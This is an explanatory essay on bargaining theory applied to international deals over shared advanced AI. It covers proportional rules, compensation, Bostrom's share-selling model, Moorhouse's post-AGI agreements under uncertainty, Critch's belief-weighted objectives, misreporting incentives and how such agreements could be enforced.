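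The product rule does not always give each party its full proportional share. Conitzer and colleagues proved that it guarantees proportionality up to one issue, meaning that each party would reach its proportional share if it could reverse one decision of its choice. This is a good guarantee when there are many decisions of similar importance, because reversing one would make little difference. For a shared AI it could be almost worthless. Suppose nations A and B disagree about three matters, and both give 90 points to how much risk the project should take and 5 to each of the others. Under the product rule, one nation decides on risk and the other decides the two minor matters, so they get 90 and 10 points. The guarantee still holds for the nation with 10, because reversing the decision on risk would give it 100.

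A compromise on the main issue helps if one exists. If both nations valued a middle level of risk at 60 points, they could adopt it and each win one minor matter, for a total of 65 points each. The product of their scores would rise from 900 to 4,225. But there may be no middle option when the question is whether to train a particular model.

### Compensation for people who bear the risk

Most people whom an advanced AI could harm would have no part in these decisions. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligent system, she shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. The paper calls this principle universal benefit, and it covers at least everyone alive at the transition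 to superintelligence.

Compensation differs from sharing out of generosity because, in the terms used for fallbacks, the girl starts with a right not to face the danger, and the developers owe her something for infringing it. But she cannot refuse the arrangement. A payment made only if things go well is also no use to her if the danger kills her, which is partly why Bostrom and colleagues want compensation for the risk itself, whether or not the harm occurs.

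They also propose epsilon-magnanimity (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small amount), the principle that an extremely rich world should meet any widely acceptable need that costs only a tiny fraction of its resources. They calculate that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size in 2017. A very rich state that gave 0.1% of its income to foreigners could transform their lives, and whether it gave anything might matter more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

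This changes the problem from finding the right split to making sure no one gets nothing. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, can do that if every party takes part in the bargaining, since the product is zero if any party gains nothing. But it doesn't protect people outside the treaty. A guaranteed minimum for everyone could cover them, and the signatories might have to give up very little to provide it.

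Dividing the benefits would not settle rivalry between the signatories. A family can have enough food, but two neighbouring governments cannot both have the stronger army. Bostrom and colleagues offer a partial answer in their principle of continuity, which favours a path that avoids needlessly concentrating wealth and power or reshuffling who holds them. People who expect to lose from such upheavals have a selfish reason to support it. Nations that are poor today may like it less, since it also preserves the order that made them poor.

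### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes a way to divide ownership without a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government rules, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares. He argues that countries already understand and enforce property rights, while a purpose-built treaty organisation might take years to set up and then fail under pressure.

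In Bostrom's example, a single American company has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company could allocate the most powerful shares to key parties. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Profits would therefore be divided differently from control. Bostrom says the exact numbers are only illustrations.

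The company would remain subject to American law, so Washington could still block a dangerous product. To reassure foreign investors, the United States would commit in law not to seize the company, and the company could place data centres abroad. Several foreign countries could also hold keys that keep the American data centres running, so that a large enough group of them, but no single country, could shut the centres down.

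Bostrom bases his case for fairness on a comparison between the company and an AI project that the American government owns. The government project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's people who aren't American. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for a government project in which all American citizens have equal stakes. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of stocks, which he uses to approximate who would own the company.

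Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the gap between them is small. The estimate for stocks also describes how profits would be divided better than how control would be, since some shares would carry a thousand times as many votes as others. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but answers that charities and public funds could buy shares for them, and that people in these countries would have even less influence under most realistic alternatives.

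Selling shares also differs from dividing them because an investor who pays the market price has already paid for the profits the market expects, and gains only if the company does better than that. Open investment lets people with money to invest insure themselves against being left behind, but it does not compensate the girl in Azerbaijan. A treaty that gave every country some equity for free would come closer. MacAskill's draft for an international project would do this with 10% of the equity.

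Shares also leave the choice of the AI's objective to the company's leaders and the host government. A foreign government with 20% of the stock would receive dividends and some votes, but it would not decide what the system does. Bostrom expects that rivals such as China might continue their own projects even after investing heavily, because the United States could restrict access to the most capable systems on security grounds. He thinks investment would at best make them race a little less hard.

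### Two systems or one?

Rivals could also agree to divide whatever the technology eventually brings. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, March 2026), Fin Moorhouse argued that the United States and China should both prefer a promise to share future power or resources to a gamble on which of them wins. Each would keep its own system and values. He thought this would make the world more diverse, and that two systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and trade between people with different moral views.

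A commenter called OscarD replied that one jointly built superintelligence would be better. He worried that two powers that had divided the universe between them could still threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in a race to claim them. He proposed giving each country some influence within the AI's "moral parliament", in which different moral views share control of a decision. He expected one system to find compromises more easily than two governments could, and also to enforce the agreement.

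In the three-field example, A and B each get 50 points if they split every field in half and never trade, but each can get 59.4 if they trade according to their priorities. A single system could make that trade internally, but two separate systems could make it too if each side trusted the other to deliver. The case for one system is stronger when each side cares about what happens in the other's half, because a joint system could restrict the practices that one side hates most and the other would miss least.

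OscarD also suggested a version without fixed shares, in which the two countries agree on a process of moral reflection, train the system on Western and Chinese texts, and let it reach its own conclusions. Both governments might sign because each believes that honest reflection would prove it right. At least one would presumably be disappointed, and it might reject the result if it still controlled an army or a data centre. OscarD admitted that the proposal was far outside what politicians would currently consider, but he thought it was nearly as feasible as a deal to share resources.

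A single shared AI would also leave no other system to correct its mistakes. Forethought nevertheless attributes most of the benefit of an international project to a monopoly on developing AGI and to limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly without those limits could be worse than a divided world.

Michael Dickens, another commenter on finm's post, objected to both plans. If the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much prefer that they agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to build it safely. After that, they could agree on what the system should do.

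His objection concerns the decision that the two countries cannot divide. Half of the future's resources or half the seats in a moral parliament would be worthless if the system killed everyone, and neither country can opt out of that risk alone. This is a good reason to settle safety first. But negotiations over safety and benefits may be hard to separate, because each government might refuse to wait if it feared the other would use the delay to get ahead and take everything. A credible promise to share the benefits would make waiting less dangerous for both.

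## How does uncertainty about the future change the bargain?

Two nations in an AI race may both want a promise to share the benefits because neither knows who would win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can make a deal that suits them both before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. In the two-nation example, A and B knew their fallbacks exactly, so they lacked this reason to cooperate.

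Fin Moorhouse, who proposed such a promise between the United States and China, gives a numerical example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others, and will end up with 10,000 units, while the other will have 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning.

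Moorhouse assumes that both countries value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Utility is then the base-10 logarithm of a country's units, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If the countries agree to split everything evenly, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

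Each country gains from the deal only because it no longer risks ending up with almost nothing. The deal creates no new resources, and each country could already expect about 5,000 units on average from the race.

### What uneven odds do to the split

Call the countries A and B, and let p be A's chance of winning. The race is then worth 10^(4p) units for certain to A and 10^(4(1 − p)) to B. Any deal has to give each country at least that much, and the surplus is whatever remains:

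surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Surplus | Split under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 to 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 7,850 to 2,150 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 8,850 to 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 | 9,380 to 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 9,850 to 150 |

The surplus shrinks as the odds diverge because A's minimum rises much faster than B's falls. Each 25-point increase in A's chance multiplies A's minimum by ten and divides B's by ten, but B's starts at only 100 units, so it can't fall by much.

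An even split gives A a utility of about 3.7, the logarithm of 5,000. A prefers the race if 4p is more than 3.7, where p is its chance of winning, so p must be above about 92%. B prefers the race if A's chance is below about 8%. Between those odds, both countries prefer an even split to competing.

They might still bargain for something other than an even split. At 80–20 odds, the fallbacks are the average utilities of the race, 3.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If A gets x units, Nash's rule maximises

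(log x − 3.2) × (log(10,000 − x) − 0.8).

| Units for A | Units for B | A's gain in utility | B's gain in utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.65 | 2.68 | 1.73 |
| 7,850 | 2,150 | 0.69 | 2.53 | 1.76 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 1.66 |

The product is largest when A gets about 7,850 units. For all the odds in the first table, Nash's rule gives each country a share close to its chance of winning, although the rule does not require this.

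### Who gains from waiting?

Moorhouse proves that waiting to sign never raises the expected surplus, as long as both countries share one estimate of the odds and revise it rationally. This holds even though a country that is behind might hope for its luck to turn first. For example, if A's chance is 80% and both countries expect a year of news to move it to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability, the surplus would average about 6,600 units after that year, compared with 8,409 now.

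The leader may be the one that wants to wait. If the countries always divided the surplus equally, A would get about 5,800 units today but an average of about 6,700 if it waited a year. Moorhouse replies that B can make up the difference by offering A a larger part of today's surplus, and both will still do better than by waiting. Under Nash's rule, B doesn't need to offer A anything extra in this case. A can have 7,850 units now or gamble on getting either 9,380 or 6,410 later, and it values that gamble at only about 7,750.

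An early deal may also appeal to people who object to bargains that reward strength. When the two countries are equally likely to win the race, neither can use its strength to demand more. Moorhouse compares this to the "veil of ignorance", the philosophical idea of choosing rules before knowing one's place in society. The comparison is loose, because countries with no chance of winning the race already know it.

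### How much depends on the assumptions?

These large gains come from the assumption about risk. If each country valued resources in proportion to their amount, a fair coin toss for everything would be as good as an even split, and the countries would gain nothing from a deal. A square-root utility function lies between these cases.

| Assumption | Value of the race at even odds | Surplus | A's chances at which both accept an even split |
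|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 100 | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
| Square-root utility | 2,550 | 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| Utility proportional to units | 5,000 | None | None |
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 units | 3,000 | 4,000 | 27% to 73% |

Governments mostly concerned with their own people's safety and comfort probably resemble the first row. A government that wants its system to spread as far as possible may value the last unit almost as much as the first. If A is like this, B has logarithmic utility, and their odds are even, Nash's rule gives A about 8,620 units and B only 1,380. B gets less because it is much more afraid of losing, and this fear reduces its share about as much as a large technological deficit would.

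The countries also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, they can still make a deal, because each will accept anything above 1,585 units. If each thinks its chance is 95%, each wants at least 6,310 units, and there aren't enough for both. With square-root utility, they can't make a deal if both put their chances above about 70%. Rivals are often both overconfident, and this also undermines the case against waiting, since each side will expect the news to favour it.

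The most doubtful assumption may be that the winner takes nearly everything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage. The country would need to limit its rivals' retaliation to a level of harm it could tolerate, and against nuclear powers that would take several difficult technical achievements at once. Even then, its lead might be brief, or it might not want to destroy its rivals.

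If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the race would be worth 3,000 units to each country instead of 100. Both would still prefer an even split, but the surplus would fall by more than half, and the leader would reject that split once its chance of winning passed 73%.

But governments act on what they fear as well as on what is technically possible. Patell and Guest warn that a country that expects a rival to threaten its survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Moorhouse's numbers don't include this risk. If there were a 10% chance that such a war left both countries with 1 unit, and their odds were otherwise even, the value of the race would drop from 100 units to about 63. The change is small because losing the race was already disastrous.

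### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

A government that signs early may know too little to judge what it is giving up. Moorhouse considers this the main objection to early deals. He worries that the government will later see that it reasoned poorly even given what it knew at the time. He distinguishes this from the regret of losing a bet, which both sides expect when they sign.

He gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of stock markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country could similarly trade its claim on future AI resources for debt relief, and have no way to earn it back once it understood its value.

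Moorhouse would limit deals rather than forbid them. One safeguard is to cap the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. In his example, if the countries promise only that the winner will leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the value of the race rises from 100 units to 3,000, the same effect as the milder defeat in the table's last row. Measured in utility, this promise provides about 87% of the gain from a full even split. Even a promise of 1% would provide almost 60%. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding near-total loss, so cautious governments could start with a small guarantee.

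The countries could also name a future AI model in advance and let it cancel the deal if one of them had seriously misjudged the terms. Courts release people from contracts made under duress or by certain kinds of mistake, but poor judgement alone is usually not enough. A clause with broader grounds than these would be hard to apply, because the country that lost the race would have a strong incentive to describe its bad luck as a mistake.

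A third possibility is an agreement that covers only the next 20 years, after which the countries negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. Renegotiating an AI agreement would lose much of the benefit of signing early, because the countries might know by then who was ahead.

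O'Keefe explains in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* why a long list of detailed terms would not solve the problem either. Negotiators don't know which future they will face and can't list all the possibilities, and the future may be so unfamiliar that their terms no longer make sense. Ordinary contracts can have a milder version of this problem. For example, an American business rented a neon sign, and then wartime restrictions on night lighting, which the contract had not anticipated, made the sign useless.

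O'Keefe proposes that the parties set standards now and agree to be bound by later decisions about how to apply them. A treaty could promise B a fifth of the benefits from AI and let arbitrators who understand the technology decide, decades later, whether those benefits include computing power or minerals from an asteroid.

This works less well if the principle is too vague. If the two countries promised only to "share fairly" and interpreted that after A had won, A would be strong enough to insist on its own reading. They need to fix B's share while the odds are still uncertain, because the insurance depends on it, but they can define what they are sharing later.

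States also can't rely on treaty law to escape bad terms. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change in circumstances that it did not foresee, if the change removed an essential basis for its consent and radically transformed its remaining duties. O'Keefe cites a legal scholar's finding that no state had ever relied on this doctrine successfully in court. It might be even harder to use here, since states signing a treaty about advanced AI would foresee radical change.

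### When the nations expect different things

Disagreement about who will win can prevent a deal, but other factual disagreements can make a deal more attractive. Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

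If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. It could instead give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will look red, while Bob thinks there is a 90% chance it will look green. Each therefore expects 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to sharing.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow the plan, because the cake's colour does not change how much either of them values a share. With equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, since two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole is worth 30. If either person's weight is more than two-thirds, that person always gets the whole cake. Critch shows that no fixed weights let both of them expect a utility of 27, even if the robot breaks ties by colour.

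His theorem describes what a Pareto optimal AI has to do instead. At each step, it must choose the action that maximises

(A's starting weight × the probability A gave to what the AI has observed × A's expected utility) + (the same product for B).

The AI calculates each nation's expected utility from that nation's own beliefs. It also gives more weight to whichever nation better predicted what the AI has observed. If the nations have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

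Suppose A and B start with equal weights and disagree about whether inspectors will find a serious fault in their shared AI during its first year. A gives a 90% chance that they won't, and B gives 30%. If the inspectors find no serious fault, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and B's to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.6, gives A 75% of the weight and B 25%.

A had given a fault only a 10% chance, while B had given it 70%, so if the inspectors do find one, the new weights are 12.5% for A and 87.5% for B. A confident nation and a worried one could both like this arrangement, because the worried nation gains priority when its worries prove justified. Before the inspection, each expects its own weight to average about 69%.

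The version of the 100-unit example with diminishing returns, where A's utility is 20√x and B's is 10√(100 − x), can illustrate the effect of the weights. Here we assume that engineers can repair any fault, so the capacity is worth the same to each nation either way.

| What happens | A's weight | B's weight | Units for A | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed | 50% | 50% | 80 | 179 | 45 |
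| Weights shift, no fault | 75% | 25% | 97 | 197 | 16 |
| Weights shift, fault | 12.5% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 55 | 96 |

With fixed weights, A gets 179 and B gets 45 for certain. With shifting weights, A expects 183 on average and B expects 72, each by its own forecast. Both would therefore choose shifting weights, which let the AI settle their bet.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Both nations expect to gain from the bet, but it makes the total smaller whatever the inspectors find. The two utilities add up to 224 under fixed weights. With the bet, they add up to 214 if there is no fault and 151 if there is one. Alice and Bob likewise end up with a total of 30 instead of 40. Someone who thinks the AI should maximise total welfare will see the bet as a waste that the two parties accept only because at least one of them is wrong.

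*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses this problem, which economists call spurious unanimity. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. Ann would gain 30 points in one state of the world and lose 70 in the other, and for Bob the two states are reversed. If each is 80% sure that the state that favors them is the real one, both expect to gain 10 points and support the reform. But whichever state is real, one of them loses 70 points and the other gains only 30.

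A planner with one forecast and one fixed set of weights can respect every agreement between parties with different beliefs only by ignoring some parties altogether. Critch avoids this problem by letting the weights change. Kurata and Nakamura have the planner respect agreements only where the parties want the same outcomes, and build its forecasts from theirs. If Ann thinks an event has a 60% to 80% chance and Bob thinks 20% to 30%, the planner must consider at least one estimate between 30% and 60%, so it cannot use 80% alone.

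A shared AI could follow both approaches in different areas. To prevent an epidemic that both nations fear, it could combine their forecasts without changing anyone's priority. Where their aims conflict, a bet may persuade both governments to sign. That is a reason to allow some betting, but a weaker one when citizens who never chose the bet would bear the loss.

Governments should also compare their evidence before they bet. If A is 90% sure that the inspectors will find nothing and B is only 30% sure, one of them may know something the other doesn't. Critch's theorem assumes that each nation knows what the other believes and still keeps its own view. He suggests that if this isn't the case, a nation might accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information. If sharing evidence led both nations to the same forecast, they would no longer have a reason to bet.

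### Would the losing nation stay?

A nation that loses priority has the same aims but less chance of achieving them. Having accepted this risk when it signed does not give it a reason to stay. Critch and Russell (2017) say in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts could help negotiations succeed if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They leave for later work the case in which the parties keep some control over the AI, which is the normal situation for states.

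The losses can also accumulate. B's weight is 25% after the clean inspection, and four more surprises of the same size would reduce it to about 0.4%. If a nation gave an event zero probability and it happened, the nation would lose all its weight at once, and no later success could restore it.

This happened in a small experiment by Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They placed a simulated agent on a grid that represented a frozen lake. The first party wanted it to reach one goal and believed every move would work as intended. The second party wanted it to reach a different goal and believed each move had a 20% chance of going wrong. On a lake where every move worked, the agent headed for the second party's goal at first, but turned towards the first party's goal after eight moves. On a slippery lake, the agent's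 first move went wrong, so the first party's weight fell to zero and the agent went to the second party's goal.

Desai and colleagues thought the losing party might be tempted to end the cooperation, so they then estimated how it would rate its prospects along the way, using 100 simulations from each position. On the slippery lake, the loser's expectations collapsed at once. On the other lake, they stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Neither simulated party could leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how anyone would respond to it.

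In the inspection example, A has a good reason to leave if the inspectors find a fault, because its utility drops to 55 and it could get 80 alone. The treaty could prevent this by limiting the bet so that neither nation falls below its fallback. A would then keep at least 16 units of capacity, which gives it 80, and B would get 92 instead of 96 when there is a fault. Before the inspection, A would expect about 186 and B about 69, so both would still prefer the limited bet to fixed weights.

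The limit removes A's reason to leave only if A's fallback is still 80 when the bet is settled. If A has improved its own AI in the meantime and could now get 100 alone, the treaty would give it 20 points less than leaving would.

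## Will states report honestly and keep the agreement?

A treaty can protect A's fallback only if B knows what that fallback is, and each state has an incentive to overstate its own. In the example of 100 units of capacity, B's fallback is the utility of 10 it could get alone. If B claims 20 and A believes it, Nash's rule maximises (2x − 80) × (80 − x) instead of (2x − 80) × (90 − x), and A's share, x, falls from 65 to 60. B's utility rises from 35 to 40 and A's falls from 130 to 120.

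| A's claimed fallback (truth: 80) | B's claimed fallback (truth: 10) | Best x | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 65 | 130 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| 80 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 55 |
| 100 | 10 | 70 | 140 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 65 | 130 | 35 |
| 120 | 50 | No deal | 80 | 10 |

In the fifth row, both nations exaggerate by the equivalent of 10 units, so the lies cancel out. In the last row, A claims to need 60 units and B claims to need 50. No split of 100 units can satisfy both claims, so the talks fail, even though half the machine would match the true fallbacks.

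Inspectors could expose some of these claims by counting chips and power stations. It is much harder to check how good an unreleased model is, and a government with a strong one might have to reveal its secrets to prove it.

### Claims about risk

A government can also hide how much it fears failure. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that a party can therefore gain by claiming to be less risk-averse than it is. In an earlier case, B got only about 17 of the 50 units that cooperation adds because it valued the first units much more than later ones. If B had convinced A that it valued them all equally, it would have got 25.

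Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that if two parties use Nash's rule to divide a single good, each does best to claim the least risk-averse utility it can, whatever the other claims. If neither can claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be neutral about it and they split the good equally. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that this lying helps the more risk-averse party, because a party that is already close to neutral has little risk aversion to hide.

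Gómez doubts that a party willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. If governments can claim to like risk, many outcomes become possible, and the side that commits to its claim first has an advantage. In a case like B's, the more risk-averse party could get between a quarter and a half of the good, or 12.5 to 25 of the 50 units.

Caution also doesn't always weaken a government's bargaining position. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that under Nash's rule the important risks are those with bad outcomes, such as a collapse of the talks. A government that is cautious about almost everything else can still be a tough negotiator if a collapse doesn't frighten it much.

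A shared AI might even reverse the link between risk aversion and worse terms. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that when an agreement could leave a party worse off than no agreement, the more risk-averse party can get better terms, because the others have to offer more before it will sign. An agreement to build a joint system that might fail dangerously would carry this kind of risk. A party may then want to look more risk-averse than it is, and Osborne found a similar incentive in a model where each side tries to outlast the other. A mediator therefore can't correct the reports by assuming that every government understates its fears.

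When a bargain covers several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this for two parties, with a fairly reassuring result. According to Kıbrıs, if both sides' best strategy is to claim straight-line utilities, the outcome is the same as if each had owned half of everything and traded at market prices. For shared goods, which for nations might include safety research, Kıbrıs needs stronger assumptions. Without them, the lies can lead to an outcome that both parties would want to change.

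### What no procedure can guarantee

A better procedure might reward honesty, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this has limits even in a very simple trade. Suppose A has a model that B wants to buy. Each nation knows what the model is worth to itself and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion.

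Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can meet four conditions at once: A sells whenever B values the model more than A does, both nations do best by reporting their values honestly, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to pay. B can lower the price by understating how much it values the model, and A can raise it by overstating. To remove both temptations, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.7 billion on average, as much as the two nations could expect to gain from trading.

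Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes the sale only when the model is worth at least $25 billion more to B than to A. The two sides can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if B's is higher. If the model is worth $40 billion to A and $60 billion to B, A will ask for $51.7 billion and B will offer $48.3 billion. The sale fails, and the nations forgo a gain of $20 billion. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

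The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that neither side minds risk, and that any value within each side's range is possible. The ranges must also overlap, because if everyone knew that the model was worth less than $50 billion to A and more than $50 billion to B, they could trade at $50 billion without either side reporting its value.

A bargain over a shared AI doesn't fit all these assumptions. Computing capacity is divisible, and *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, cites a proof by Preston McAfee that efficient trade can be possible when quantities are continuous. The nations' values are probably not independent either, because both depend on how useful and dangerous the technology turns out to be. States would also trade several things at once, such as chips and data, and economists are still studying such cases. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset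 Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines when two parties can trade two assets efficiently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that talks over a shared AI must waste something, but it gives negotiators a reason to distrust any procedure that is supposed to secure honesty without any waste.

Even a procedure that rewards honesty may not produce it. In an experiment reported in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012), a large enough bonus for reaching a settlement made truthful bids the best strategy, but people still shaded their bids.

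### Asking fewer questions

Negotiators could choose a rule that doesn't need the information states would distort. If everyone accepts that A's fallback is at most 100 and B's is at most 30, any x between 50 and 70 leaves both nations at least as well off as they would be alone. A treaty that sets x at 60 doesn't rely on either nation's report of its fallback, although they still have to agree on 60.

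*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a mediator never sees a utility number. The mediator needs to know each party's favourite outcome. It starts with any proposal and asks each party in which direction it would like the proposal to move. It then adjusts the proposal, giving more weight to parties that are further from their favourites, and repeats this until the weighted directions cancel out.

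In the two-nation example, A's favourite is x = 100 and B's is x = 0. At x = 80, A is 20 from its favourite and B is 80 from its own, so B pulls four times as hard as A and x falls. The pulls balance at x = 50, where A gets 100 and B gets 50.

Gupta and colleagues prove that if the method converges, no small change to the result would help every party. The method treats the parties symmetrically, and its result stays the same if a party stretches its utility scale unevenly without changing its ranking of outcomes, so pretending to be less afraid of risk has no effect. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lack this protection, and they prove that no method can always find either solution from directions alone.

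The proof that the method always converges assumes that each party's losses grow smoothly and ever faster as the outcome moves away from its favourite. The straight lines in the two-nation example break this assumption, but the method still works there. In one test with ten simulated investors, the mediator worked out the directions from yes-or-no comparisons between portfolios. More questions gave better results, and the largest trials used 10,000 for each investor at every step, which is more than any foreign ministry would answer.

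More seriously, the method ignores fallbacks. It puts x at 50 whether A could get 80 or 180 alone, but A would leave if it could get 180. Parties can also lie about their favourites, which Gupta and colleagues don't study. Suppose A actually likes x = 70 best, because it cares about some of B's projects. If A admits this, the pulls balance at x = 35, where A gets 70, less than its fallback. If A claims to want everything, x is 50.

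Governments might instead let the AI learn their priorities from feedback. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest participant can do almost unlimited damage to some versions that combine several people's preferences. The participant can distort what the model does on matters people care about by exaggerating a preference on a matter nobody really cares about.

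Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a training method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of participants. For a project with nine founding states, that is one-ninth. This limit comes from voting theory, where any rule that never rewards lying must either always follow the same voter or consider only two fixed options.

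A partial remedy for dishonest reporting is to estimate each participant's priorities separately and take the median on every issue, so that an extreme claim has little more effect than a moderate one. This requires that the AI's behaviour on one issue can vary independently of its behaviour on the others. It also works better with more participants, so it is more useful for a large membership than for the United States and China alone.

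### When one side could take everything

Even if states report honestly, they may not keep their promises. Two rivals may both willingly promise a share of the benefits before they know who will win the race. But as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, the winner no longer has an incentive to share once it has superintelligence. Sanctions and a bad reputation would do little to deter a country that can dominate all the others.

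Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use such a lead to destroy them. A promise is convincing only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. The leaders who made the promise may also lose office, or change their minds once they have the power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might never be able to.

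They are more optimistic about cases where a rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive lead or would abuse one, since modest reassurance may then be enough to keep the rival from attacking first. The promise also only has to last until the rival catches up.

Fin Moorhouse's essay for Forethought describes several ways to enforce a deal between great powers. One is for both countries to grow at the same pace, so that neither is ever strong enough to win by betraying the other once. Each can then punish small violations, and both have a future worth protecting.

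Suppose the split at x = 65 gives A 130 points and B 35 every year. Either nation could seize the whole machine for one year, after which both would permanently return to separate systems. A would gain 70 points once and then lose 50 a year, so it will keep the deal if it values each year at least 58% as much as the year before. B would gain 65 points once and then lose only 25 a year, so it must be more patient, valuing each year at least 72% as much as the year before. At x = 60, the threshold is 67% for both. A slightly more equal split than Nash's would be easier to enforce in this example, because B would lose more by breaking the deal.

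If the seizure could be permanent, A would compare 130 a year from keeping the agreement with 200 a year from breaking it, and would break it however patient it was. Growing in step works only if each country can see what the other is building, and Moorhouse worries that a country could develop the decisive technologies in secret.

The two powers could also keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could attack without fearing retaliation. For AI, each side might preserve a way to disable the other's systems. Even a threat that might fail can be enough. In Moorhouse's example of the race, the winner controls 10,000 units and would owe the loser 5,000. If the winner values every tenfold increase equally, a 7.5% risk of ending up with one unit is enough to make it hand over the 5,000. If it values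 every unit equally, the risk has to be about 50%. But a hidden breakthrough in defence could remove the threat, and until then both countries have to rely on systems that an enemy can disable.

Both approaches depend on verification. Nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and Moorhouse thinks AI might make it possible to check compliance without exposing other secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop such systems rather than share them, supports independent checks by the United States and China, so neither has to trust a common inspector. But software is easier to hide than a missile silo, and these methods would still be fairly new when the stakes were highest.

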